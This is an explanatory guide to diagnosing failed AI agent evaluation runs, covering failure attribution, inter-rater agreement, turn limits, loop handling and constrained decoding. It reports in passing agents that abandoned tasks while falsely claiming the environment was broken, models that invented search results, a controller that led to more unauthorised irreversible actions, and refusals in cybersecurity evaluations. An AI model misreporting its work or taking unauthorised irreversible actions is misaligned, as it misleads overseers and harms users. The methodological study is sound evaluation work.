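Runs with the same score can fail for different reasons. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reviewed 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks. One of the nine models refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Two models made tool calls in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one every turn. A refusal or a blocked request lowers the success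 rate without showing that the agent lacked the skill.

### Finding the event that ended a run

The reader can work through each run in this order:

1. Compare the final records with the task, to confirm that the run really failed.
2. Read forward from the first turn and note every error, whatever caused it, and whether the agent recovered.
3. Find the first event after which success was no longer possible.
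4. Assign that event to one cause.
5. Save the turn number, the model's raw text, the executed call, the tool's reply and a one-sentence reason for the label.

The event that ends a run is often not its first error. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the public ranking HAL, reports that almost every run on two benchmarks contained at least one failed tool call, including the runs that succeeded. Runs in which the agent corrected a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as the others.

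Some events, such as refunding the wrong customer, make a run a failure whatever the agent does next. A rejected call is less clear, because the agent could have tried again in another format. There, the team can look for the first event from which the run never recovered. If the model wrote a valid call and the parser rejected it, I would attribute the failure to the parser, even if a more capable model might have found a workaround. The label identifies what ended the run, but it doesn't show that the run would otherwise have succeeded.

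| Cause | When to assign it |
|---|---|
| Model | The agent had what it needed but chose wrongly, refused or gave up |
| Parser | The model wrote a valid call, and the harness dropped or changed it |
| Environment | The mock environment refused or mishandled a valid action |
| Scorer | The final records were correct, but the scorer rejected them or never ran |
| Limit | The harness stopped a run that was still making progress |
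| Unknown | The transcript doesn't settle the question |

Refusals need a separate count within the "model" row. A label for other causes is also useful, because none of the six labels fits a conflict between instructions well. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web questions, the task instructions required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the harness instructions required them to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models submitted their explanation for abstaining as the answer.

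*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent detailed guidance from AISI and METR staff, who wrote it with researchers from other institutions. They suggest asking a language model to find the "critical juncture" where the agent departed from the known solution. This is a good way to find passages worth reading, but the agent may have taken another valid route.

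The agent's own explanation for a failed run is also weak evidence. Dubois and colleagues found models that abandoned a task and claimed it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. The reader should check any such claim against the environment's own log.

### The six runs in the invented example

After reading the transcripts, the team fills in this table:

| Scenario | Event that ended the run | Cause |
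|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | Turn 3: the parser rejects a valid call in a code block, and the agent gives up | Parser |
| Resend a lost parcel | Turn 5: the parser rejects a valid call after a speaker label, and the agent repeats it until the run ends | Parser |
| Refund a damaged item | Turn 2: the mock environment refuses to list the policy folder, and the agent ends the run | Environment |
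| Merge two accounts | Turn 12: the harness stops the agent after it has moved the orders but before it closes the duplicate account | Limit |
| Correct a delivery address | Turn 4: the agent changes the billing address instead and ends the run | Model |
| Exchange a size | Turn 6: the agent sends out the same size again | Model |

A second reader should label all six runs without seeing the first reader's labels. Dubois and colleagues also recommend that readers not know which result the researchers expect. Suppose the second reader agrees on five runs but blames the model for the unfinished merger, because the agent spent four turns asking the customer to confirm details it already had. A third reader blames the limit, because the agent completed a new step in each of its last three turns.

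Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers after allowing for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each reader assigned labels at random in the proportions they used. In the invented example, p_o is 5/6 and p_e is 11/36, so kappa is 0.76. If the second reader had also blamed the model for the refund, kappa would have fallen to 0.50. With so few runs, publishing both readers' labels is more informative than publishing kappa.

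Kappa is more useful for larger samples. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents gather enough evidence before actions such as refunds. Two annotators independently reviewed 120 of their cases. They agreed 95.8% of the time on whether the evidence supported the action (kappa 0.87) and 86.7% of the time on whether it established each separate requirement (kappa 0.74). A third annotator settled the disagreements.

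### Labelling many transcripts with a language model

Six short transcripts are quick to read, but an evaluation with hundreds of long ones may need a language model for much of the labelling. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people first read a sample that includes runs with tool errors and runs that stopped near a limit. The labelling model should then get exact definitions and an "other" category, and it should cite the passage that supports each label.

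One example is a cybersecurity evaluation in which a model scored unexpectedly low. Reading some transcripts revealed refusals, but a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of them. A language model that sorted whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, agreed with a researcher's labels 99.0% of the time. However, only one researcher supplied those labels, and refusals are easier to recognise than the cause of a failed run, so a team shouldn't expect the same accuracy when labelling causes.

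Kapoor and colleagues used language models to label 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into a barrier in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On two of the benchmarks, the agent's answer violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of failures. A single run could have both problems, and neither label identifies what caused the failure, so the environment may have caused fewer than 40% of the failures.

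By reading transcripts, Kapoor and colleagues also found that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. No success rate would have revealed this. They had already paid for the runs when they found it, and they excluded that agent's results.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) recommends comparing how often a problem occurs in successful and failed runs. A problem that is just as common in successful runs is probably not what makes runs fail. After a zero-success result, the team has no successful runs to compare with. It could use a stronger model's successful runs instead, although that model may recover from problems that stop a weaker one.

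### Why dropping runs can bias the result

In the invented example, only two of the six runs ended because of the model's decisions. If the team sets the other four aside, the result is zero successes in two runs, and the upper bound rises from 39% to 78%.

As with unscored runs, that bound is unreliable if the dropped runs differ from the rest. Suppose the agent would complete half of its requests correctly, but the mock environment rejects the final confirmation that every correct run needs. Every run that would have succeeded hits this fault, so the team drops it. Only runs in which the model had already failed remain, so there would be zero successes among the clean runs however many runs the team made.

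Dropping runs can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose 3 of 10 runs succeed, and the team reads only the 7 failures and drops 4 because it finds a fault in each. The score rises from 30% to 50%, even if the agent would have failed those 4 runs without the faults. The successful runs may have contained the same faults, which the team would miss because it didn't read them.

Kirgis and colleagues' work on τ-bench shows how much excluding faulty tasks can change a score. In the airline part of the benchmark, they began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively badly. Language models reviewed the transcripts, and people checked each question. The team found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those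 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents, the share of tasks an agent would solve in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply that the agents averaged a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Many of those tasks may have been impossible to pass as written, and excluding them was reasonable. But a search that starts from low scores is more likely to find errors that cause failures than errors that let agents pass, so the corrected score may be too high. Repairing the 25 tasks and rerunning them would show how well the agents do on them.

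Without assumptions about the four set-aside runs, the team in the invented example can say only that between zero and four of them would have succeeded with a working apparatus and enough turns. To learn more, the team should repair the parser and the mock environment, repeat the control runs, and rerun all six scenarios, including the two that the model got wrong. All the new runs would then use the same apparatus, and the team wouldn't have to decide which old results to keep. It should choose the number of new runs beforehand, because repeating the test until something succeeds would also bias the result. It should leave the 12-turn limit unchanged for now, since changing it is one of the proposed fixes and needs its own comparison.

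### Spurious and real failures

In 2024, METR proposed another way of handling failures in evaluations of dangerous abilities. It called failures spurious if they had little to do with the model's underlying ability and had an easy fix that would work for nearly all tasks. Examples included refusals and a bug that cut off the task instructions. It called failures real if they had no obvious fix, such as when a model reasoned badly about a difficult technical concept. METR also recognised tradeoffs, where a fix for one task might cause problems on others, such as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

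METR allowed evaluators to treat a spurious failure in three ways: fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the run by hand and let it continue, or count it as a success. It described its recommendations as informed guesses, not confirmed by experiment. Counting a blocked run as a success can make sense when evaluators are checking whether a model might be dangerous after a little more work, because the error is on the cautious side. For the invented shop, however, this approach would credit the agent with refunds it never made.

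Correcting a run by hand has a different problem: it can add human help. Someone who knows the solution chooses when to step in, and the correction tells the agent that it had gone wrong. If a person reminds the agent to compare the billing and delivery addresses and it then succeeds, the agent and the person produced the result together.

The objection is much weaker when the person only does what the faulty software should have done. For example, passing on a valid cancellation exactly as the model wrote it gives the agent no hint. But the person still has to judge which calls are valid, and may be more lenient with a run that looks promising. Hand-corrected runs can therefore help the team find out whether a fault mattered, but the team should report them separately and calculate its success rate from full reruns.

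In their newer guidance, Dubois and colleagues put environment problems first because these problems can distort a measurement of ability. They also advise evaluators to apply systematic statistics to the labelled transcripts instead of drawing conclusions from a few striking examples.

### Reporting coverage

When a run ends early, Lin and colleagues leave it unscored if the infrastructure failed, but count it as a failure if the agent made a wrong decision, sent an invalid tool call or used up its budget through its own behaviour. They also publish coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number of planned runs. Their harness could retry a request after a temporary network error, but it never automatically retried an action with consequences, since a repeated refund could pay the customer twice.

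Lin and colleagues scored every planned run in their main evaluation and 2,062 of 2,073 (99.5%) in a set of follow-up experiments. In another comparison, infrastructure failures left 194 of 1,980 runs without a score. Two configurations had only one of 33 sets of matching cases still complete, so they reported coverage for those configurations but did not estimate accuracy. They never counted an unscored run as a correct decision not to act. This precaution matters because a crashed run leaves the records untouched and can look like a correct refusal.

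To apply the rule to the invented example, the team must decide how to classify the unfinished merger. If the agent ran out of turns through its own behaviour, the run counts as a failure, and the result is 0 in 3, with 50% coverage and an upper bound of 63%. If the limit was too short for the task, the run is excluded, and the result is 0 in 2, with 33% coverage and an upper bound of 78%. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the right treatment of such limits depends on the claim. The limit is a proper part of the test when the claim is that the agent "does not" complete the task, but it can distort the result when the claim is that the agent "cannot". The team should report both results and explain the difference.

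### What a report has to disclose

Readers can check these decisions only if the report describes them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examined the original papers and public code repositories of eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents. It scored disclosure in each of five fields as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores for the fields that applied. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the older papers.

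| Field | What it covers | Average for agent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, number of tasks, version of the scorer | 0.56 |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact software environment | 0.44 |
| Model settings | Model, sampling settings, attempts per task, date | 0.56 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 |
| Failures | Named categories, with counts linked to tasks | 0.31 |

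In this pilot study, one person scored each paper once, and some decisions look inconsistent. For model settings, the SWE-bench paper received 0.5 and the paper on AgentBench, a collection of eight test environments, received 1. Yet both papers specify how the model's tokens were chosen and that it had one attempt per task, and both omit the software that ran the open models. The scores also measure only what the papers disclose, so a low score doesn't mean that the experiment was done carelessly.

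For a zero-success result, the team should disclose everything in the table, plus:

- the results of the positive and negative controls;
- the numbers of planned, completed and scored runs;
- every excluded run, with the reason and the time of the decision;
- the event that ended each failed run, with both readers' labels;
- the transcripts, with any private information removed.

The failure categories need particular care. AgentBench, the only agent paper with full marks for its failure breakdown, includes the categories "invalid format" and "invalid action". Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own reporting template includes a count of tool errors. The two rejected calls in the invented example could fall under any of these headings, and a reader would probably blame the model for them.

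## Testing a turn threshold

In the invented example, the 12-turn limit cut off the account merger. A higher limit might have let the agent finish. But "a turn threshold" could mean any of five rules, which fix different failures.

| Rule | In the invented shop | Failure it could repair | Failure it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Stop the run after 12 turns | An endless run that uses up the budget | A slow but correct run loses its last steps |
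| Minimum | Don't let the agent finish before turn 4 | The agent declares a refund done without making it | The agent keeps acting after a correct refund and pays it twice |
| Reminder | Repeat the request after three turns without a change to the records | The agent keeps asking the customer to confirm | The agent issues a refund when it was right to ask or refuse |
| Context reset | Replace the record of the run with a short summary after 8 turns | Old errors fill the prompt | The agent forgets that it has already paid the refund |
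| Hand-over | Pass the request to a stronger model or a person after 10 turns | A stuck agent leaves the customer waiting | The agent loses a run that it was about to complete |

Counting turns is a crude way to enforce a minimum, because an agent can spend four turns without doing any work. A harness can check the work instead. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested such checks in Mingbird, a harness they wrote for small models. Mingbird accepts a task as finished only after six checks, such as whether the required files exist. With a 1.9-billion-parameter model, turning the checks on reduced the number of runs that left no files from 3 of 18 to zero. But the checks had little effect on the average score. Across four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, the largest gain was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the interval around every change included zero.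 A reminder about the agent's to-do list changed the average score by −0.08 to +0.10, with no consistent direction.

### Counting the runs that reached the limit

Before raising the turn limit, the team can count how many existing runs reached it. If the agent doesn't know the limit, raising it can change only those runs. In the original evaluation, two of the six runs reached turn 12, so a higher limit alone could have raised the result from 0 in 6 to 2 in 6 at most. Those two runs were the merger and the lost parcel. In the lost parcel run, the agent was repeating a call that the parser rejected every time, so extra turns would probably have changed nothing.

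In some evaluations, almost no run reaches the turn limit. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian et al., 2026) tested ten models on 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. For example, an agent learns that the house has no iron only after it plans to iron a suit, and then has to propose another plan. A run ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the agent reaches the turn limit, or when it goes two turns in a row without running into a new constraint. On average, 82.1% of runs ended with a valid plan and 17.9% ended under the two-turn rule, so almost none ended at the turn limit.

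Raising the limit would therefore have barely changed the scores. The two-turn rule ended nearly one run in five, so it is the threshold worth varying. Many of the remaining failures were unrelated to stopping. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a valid plan for 91% of the tasks, but only 35% of its final plans also passed a separate quality check.

### Reading lower limits from one long run

To test a turn limit, the team can run each scenario once with a high limit and use the logs to calculate what the success rate would have been at each lower limit. Suppose the team repairs the parser and the mock environment, raises the limit to 30 turns and runs the six scenarios again. Four runs succeed, at turns 8, 11, 15 and 18, and the other two fail after using all 30 turns. The success rate at any limit up to 30 is the number of runs that had succeeded by that turn, divided by six.

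| Limit | Successes in 6 runs | Turns used in total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 48 |
| 12 | 2 | 67 |
| 15 | 3 | 79 |
| 18 | 4 | 88 |
| 30 | 4 | 112 |

The old limit of 12 would have cut off two of the four successes, and turns after 18 produced no more. Running the scenarios separately at limits of 12, 15, 18 and 30 would have taken 346 turns instead of 112. Chance would also have affected each set of runs differently, which could hide the effect of the limit or create a false one. Two of the six runs needed the higher limit to succeed, but with so few runs, the Wilson interval for that share is wide, from 10% to 70%.

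The method can only test limits lower than the one used in the run, because a log that stops at turn 12 doesn't show what would have happened at turn 15. It also assumes that the first 12 turns would be the same whether the limit was 12 or 30. This assumption fails if the harness displays a turn counter, warns the agent near the end, schedules a context reset at half the limit, or divides a fixed number of tokens among the allowed turns.

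The team also has to decide how to score a run that the limit interrupts. An agent may have issued a correct refund at turn 10 and still be writing to the customer at turn 12. Wang and Huang first gave zero to every run that reached its time limit, then rescored the 58 that had left required files behind. For pi, a minimal harness, the average score with a 3.7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.71 to 0.87. A team that counts every interrupted run as a failure could mistake a slow agent for an incapable one.

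An agent with more turns can also spoil correct work. In a further experiment, *AdaPlanBench* gave four models feedback on the weaknesses of their failed plans and up to six extra turns to improve them. Accuracy rose by only about 10%, while the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by roughly 20% for the two commercial models and 40% for the two open ones. Some runs that fail at turn 30 in the invented shop might therefore have passed at turn 12. If the harness saves the shop's records after every turn, the team can score each run at each limit and find both the runs that extra turns helped and the runs they spoiled.

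### When the agent knows the limit

A stated limit can change when an agent finishes. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents two-step questions and a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents had eight actions and could answer at any time. In one condition, the prompt stated this budget, showed a counter and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong. In that condition, when the search tool kept failing, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave most of their answers on the last action.

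When the budget doubled from 8 actions to 16, the same models typically answered at action 16 instead of action 8. They made about twice as many tool calls but succeeded no more often. Few of the 16-action runs had produced an answer by action 8, so someone using them to predict results under an 8-action budget would have wrongly concluded that 8 actions were too few.

Telling an agent its limit can also improve its results. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate, averaged over conditions with working and failing search tools, was 21% when the prompt merely allowed it to answer from memory and 33% when the prompt also included the budget, the counter and the warning. The team in the invented example should therefore treat a stated limit as a separate change. If the shop's real agent will know its limit, the team needs a new set of runs at each limit it wants to compare.

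### Why extra turns may not help

Extra turns help an agent that is still making progress, but a small model that has just made a failed call may simply make it again. Gumaan measured this tendency by fixing a point in a run and comparing four possible next calls: one that fails there, the correct one, and two other wrong ones. If π(a | c) is the probability that the model writes call a in context c, the repeat probability is

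π(failed call | c) / (sum of π(a | c) over the four calls)

The average over six models was 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after the harness added the failed call and its error message to the context.

A model can write something other than these four, so the 54% is not the rate at which agents repeat failed calls. When the models always chose the most probable token, they wrote the exact failed call in 19% of the test cases after the failure and in none before it. The models were very small, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Within each family, the effect was weaker in the larger model, so a team using a model with 7 billion or more parameters should measure the effect rather than assume it.

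Most of the effect came from the text of the call itself. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. More detailed error messages made no measurable difference. A second identical failure made another repeat even more likely.

If failures reinforce each other in this way, extra turns help much less. An agent with a constant 50% chance of repeating itself on each turn would still be stuck after five more turns only 3% of the time. If earlier failures had raised that chance to 95%, it would still be stuck 77% of the time.

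One apparent fix is to delete the failed call and let the agent try again, in effect a small context reset. After correcting the parser fault described earlier, Gumaan tested this and several alternatives on 24 tasks of up to six steps, using one model with half a billion parameters.

| What the harness did with a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
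|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Kept both and told the agent not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Kept both but blocked the exact call during generation | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted the call and its error message | 80% | 33% |

Deletion caused the most repetition because it restored the context that had led to the failed call. The model always chose its most probable token, so the same context produced the same call. An agent that samples tokens at random would vary more, but Gumaan did not test this.

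Reducing repetition did not make the agent solve more tasks. In one run, when a call was blocked, the agent added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument and failed again. Telling the agent not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition, but the agent solved more tasks. Gumaan does not claim to know why. The gain comes from only 24 tasks and one model, so it needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

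### Interrupting a loop

Some loops would continue past any reasonable turn limit. Wang and Huang ran a 0.75-billion-parameter model in pi, which has no separate tool for listing a directory. The model tried to list one through the shell, wrote the path incorrectly and got an error message. It made 274 directory-listing calls, 273 of them identical. Each turn added 113 tokens to the prompt, and the run stopped only when the prompt filled the model's context window of about 32,000 tokens. The same model made more than 100 identical calls on 12 of its 18 tasks in pi.

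The model did much better on the same task in Mingbird. That harness disabled the repeated call, and after ten more attempts it cut the context from 7,033 tokens to 2,237. The agent then wrote the required file and finished with a score of 0.79. Unlike Gumaan's deletion, this reset did not return the agent to the context where its loop began. Mingbird also has its own tool for listing directories, so the reset may not fully explain the improvement.

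To measure the effect of interrupting loops, Wang and Huang switched off the Mingbird rule that steps in after eight calls in a row to the same tool or four identical calls. The average score fell by 0.41, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.61. On eight of the 18 tasks, the agent produced a required file only with the rule on, and the reverse happened on no task. They ran each task once with the rule on and once with it off, and at this model size a repeat run changes a task's score by 0.37 on average. They also built the harness they were testing, so an independent replication would be valuable.

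This gain seems to conflict with Gumaan's finding that blocking repeated calls solved no additional tasks, but differences between the two experiments could explain it. Gumaan's agent had only six steps, was graded only pass or fail, and often wrote prose instead of a call. Mingbird's agent had far more turns left after an interruption and could earn partial credit. In the invented shop, a rule that waits for eight repeats would leave the agent at most four turns to recover, so the team might have to interrupt loops earlier or also raise the turn limit.

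Some repetition is legitimate. Merging two accounts may take several calls to the same tool with different order numbers, and an agent may have to check more than once whether a payment has gone through. The team can reduce false alarms by counting only identical calls that return identical results. It can also apply the rule to old logs to see when the rule would have fired. After a zero-success result, the team has no successful runs of its own to test for false alarms, but it can use the reference solutions and a stronger model's successful runs instead.

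A harness can also break a loop by making the agent finish. Zhang and colleagues had the agent judge whether each search result was useful. After five useless results in a row, the harness forced it to answer. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the five models with statistically significant gains. Doubling the budget did not change when the agents stopped. The rule worked partly because the models often knew the answer from memory. An agent can't issue a refund from memory, so in the invented shop the same rule would mostly end failed runs sooner. The rule can also end a run just before a tool starts working again.

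### Choosing a hand-over threshold

The best time to hand over control depends on which agent takes over. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller that chooses the kind of action an agent takes next, such as asking the user or looking something up. After the controller makes the same choice a set number of times in a row, it hands control back to the original agent for the rest of the run. Liu and colleagues varied that number from two to five and measured the change in score against the agent without a controller.

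| Repeats before the hand-over | Change in score, development tasks | Change in score, new kinds of task | 95% interval for the new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.038 | +0.036 | +0.018 to +0.053 |
| 3 | +0.036 | +0.023 | +0.002 to +0.043 |
| 4 | +0.035 | +0.004 | −0.014 to +0.023 |
| 5 | +0.012 | −0.007 | −0.025 to +0.010 |

On the development tasks, thresholds of two, three and four gave almost the same gain, but on new kinds of task most of the gain had disappeared at a threshold of four. A controller that never handed back control lowered the score on the development tasks by 0.071. The gains are small, and they are uncertain because the intervals for two of the three model sizes include zero after allowing for differences between task families. The controller also led to more unauthorised irreversible actions. These results show that a threshold chosen on one set of tasks can fail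 on another, so the team should try neighbouring values and confirm its choice on unused scenarios. They don't show when a weak agent should give way to a stronger one, because control here returns to the original agent.

In the invented example's 30-turn runs, handing over to a stronger model at turn 10 would interrupt three of the small model's four successful runs, while handing over at turn 20 would interrupt none. The stronger model might still complete those three requests, but it would take over records that the small model had only partly changed, such as an account whose orders had been moved out but which had not yet been closed.

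The team should also run the stronger model alone from the first turn. Suppose the small model completes one of six requests before turn 10 and the stronger model completes four of the five it takes over, so the shop serves five of six customers. If the stronger model alone also completes five of the six, starting with the small model may have saved some money, but it did not help the shop serve more customers.

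Reminders, resets and hand-overs change the rest of a run, so the team can't work out their effects from old logs as it can for a lower maximum number of turns. The team needs new runs with and without each rule, on the same scenarios and with the same maximum, before it tests the rules together with the other fixes.

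## Testing constrained decoding

In the invented example, the parser rejected two calls, one in a code block and one after a speaker label. Constrained decoding could have prevented both rejections, but repairing the parser would fix them too. Constrained decoding would improve on that repair only by preventing calls that really are malformed.

### How token masking works

Before the model writes anything, software compiles the format, given as a grammar or a JSON schema, into a state machine. Each state stands for a position in the output, such as just after the opening brace or partway through a tool's name. In an early account of the method, Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, work out in advance which tokens each state allows. A state allows a token if at least one valid way of finishing the output would remain. Generation then repeats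 four steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The model server draws a token, and the machine moves to its next state.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and α is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is

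q(v) = p(v)/α if the state allows v, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a grammar for the invented shop allows only two replies, the tool names notify_customer and look_up_order, and the model is choosing among three first tokens.

| First token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.60 | Yes, it begins notify_customer | 0.67 |
| "look" | 0.30 | Yes, it begins look_up_order | 0.33 |
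| "Sure" | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The mask checks only the next token, so it can make an unlikely reply common. Suppose the model would nearly always continue "not" as "not possible", and as notify_customer only 1% of the time. Once the model has written "not", the mask blocks "possible" and forces the rest of notify_customer. The agent therefore notifies the customer in 67% of its replies, although the model gave that complete reply a probability of only 0.60 × 0.01, or 0.6%.

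If the model always continues "look" as look_up_order, the original probabilities are 0.6% for notify_customer and 30% for look_up_order. Sampling among complete valid replies would rescale these to 2% and 98%. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule that masking divides the original probability of each valid output by the product of the α values along the way. For notify_customer, that is 0.006/(0.90 × 0.01), which gives the 67%. Masking therefore inflates outputs that the model was unlikely to finish.

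Ordinary tools use the simple mask. To sample correctly, the software would have to weight each allowed token by the chance that the model would go on to complete a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that one method for estimating these chances can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

### What a valid format leaves open

Every reply that the model finishes under the mask fits the grammar, but a reply that hits the length limit halfway through a call is still malformed. The grammar also doesn't check whether the model chose the right tool, whether the arguments are true or whether the plan makes sense. For example, a schema can require an order number in a certain field, but it can't ensure that the number is for the order the customer meant.

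*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows this with models that don't write strictly from left to right. Every constrained tool call followed its schema, but some still failed because the location didn't match the expected text or because the model left out an argument that the schema treated as optional.

Sigdel and Baral's pilot study, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (March 2026), suggests what may happen when a weak agent makes fewer format errors. They tested a model with half a billion parameters on eight software-diagnosis tasks, with a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. They described the tools in prose, as JSON schemas, or as JSON schemas with detailed error messages. They did not constrain decoding, so the study is only indirect evidence about it.

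The agent solved nothing in 276 scored runs. Schemas reduced the average number of invalid calls per run from 5.39 to 3.72 but increased valid, useless calls from 0.93 to 3.03. The total, including calls that failed during execution, only fell from 6.86 to 6.75, so the schemas seem to have mainly replaced invalid calls with useless ones.

The 276 runs are weaker evidence than they look because they covered only eight tasks, and the three random seeds may have produced near-identical runs under deterministic decoding. The detailed error messages made no difference to the reported averages. They may not have helped, or the model may not have received them, which is worth checking.

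### Gains on small models

The strongest results in favour of constrained decoding come from *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, which tested 13 small models on 299 tasks in Bash, a language of typed commands for operating a computer. NVIDIA's security researchers generated the grammars from structured descriptions of the commands, such as their help texts. With constrained decoding, the average pass rate rose from 62.5% to 75.2%. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose from 16.7% to 59.2%, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained only one percentage point.

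In one example, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct had to complete a command that passes a list of file names to another program. After the pipe symbol, its most probable token was a line break, about three times as likely as the "x" that begins the correct program's name, xargs. The grammar didn't allow a line break there, so the mask blocked it and the model wrote the "x".

The benefit disappeared on tasks that needed loops, chains or background jobs.

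| Type of task | Tasks | Average without grammar | Average with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic input and output | 57 | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| Filtering and changing text | 65 | 55.1% | 72.5% |
| Finding information and acting on it | 139 | 56.9% | 72.2% |
| Loops, chains and similar constructs | 38 | 69.4% | 69.0% |

Across all 3,887 model-task pairs, the constrained set-up turned 676 failures into successes and 181 successes into failures. Some of the new failures occurred because the grammar left out commands that the model could have used correctly.

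In the constrained arm only, a separate program also checked each command's syntax. If it found an error, the model got the error message and a second attempt without the grammar. NVIDIA reports only the combined effect, so the grammar alone may have helped less.

These tasks also required only one command each, so they were much shorter than agent runs. If a request in the invented shop took five such commands and Qwen3-0.6B got each one right independently 59.2% of the time, it would complete 7% of requests. A team that ran six requests would still see no successes 64% of the time.

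*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) also found that the small Gemma-2-2B gained more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B when the constraint matched the code the task required. This fits NVIDIA's explanation that a grammar helps most when a model takes the right approach but makes syntax errors.

### When the right answer is no tool

Restricting an agent's output to a grammar of tool names can make it call a tool when it should decline. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured this with 200 user questions in two versions. The ten tools included a suitable one in the first version, but none was suitable in the second, where the correct answer was "None", which the grammar also allowed.

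Turning on a grammar usually changes where the reply ends as well as which tokens it can contain. Lee separated these effects by giving each model the same prompt under three conditions: free generation of up to 256 tokens, free generation that stopped at the end of the first line, and one line under the grammar. The table shows the changes in accuracy for the English questions, in percentage points.

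| Model | Correct answer | Effect of stopping early | Added effect of grammar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | A tool | −9.5 | +26.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | A tool | +0.2 | +11.0 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | A tool | +53.7 | +5.9 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |

Stopping early produced 53.7 points of the largest model's 59.6-point gain. A comparison of only free and constrained generation would have made the whole gain look like an effect of the grammar. The two effects can also cancel out. On the Korean questions with no suitable tool, stopping early lowered the smallest model's score by 20.0 points and the grammar raised it by 19.5.

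Lee also found that the grammar turned 698 wrong answers into a correct "None", and 545 of those had previously contained no readable answer. The scoring rule had not rejected a correct decision in any of the 698 cases. The grammar made the output readable, but there was no sign that it improved the model's judgment. These results come from three related models, one benchmark and one grammar engine.

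An earlier paper, *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), found the same conflict. Restricting the output to valid tool names raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on questions with no suitable tool from 83.6% to 60.9%.

None of the six scenarios in the invented example calls for a refusal, so the evaluation could measure the gain from a grammar but not this loss. The team should add scenarios that do call for a refusal, such as a request for a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow.

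### How the fix can cause a zero

A constraint can also prevent tool calls. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) report in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that a business agent in live use stopped calling its tools when its replies had to follow a JSON schema. They then tested six open-weight models with tools only, a schema only, and both. Every model called a tool in every run with tools only. When given both, the models still replied in the required format but never called a tool, even when a setting made tool use compulsory.

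Li and colleagues traced the cause to the software that ran their Qwen models. These models begin a tool call with a marker whose first character is an angle bracket, but a reply that follows the JSON schema must begin with a brace. The mask therefore set the probability of the marker's opening token to zero. Extra training on tool use didn't help, because the mask acts after the model calculates its probabilities.

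In some replies, the model invented search results, which hid the problem. In others, it filled in a field to indicate that a search was necessary, but it had no way to run one. A team that monitored only format compliance would have seen nothing wrong.

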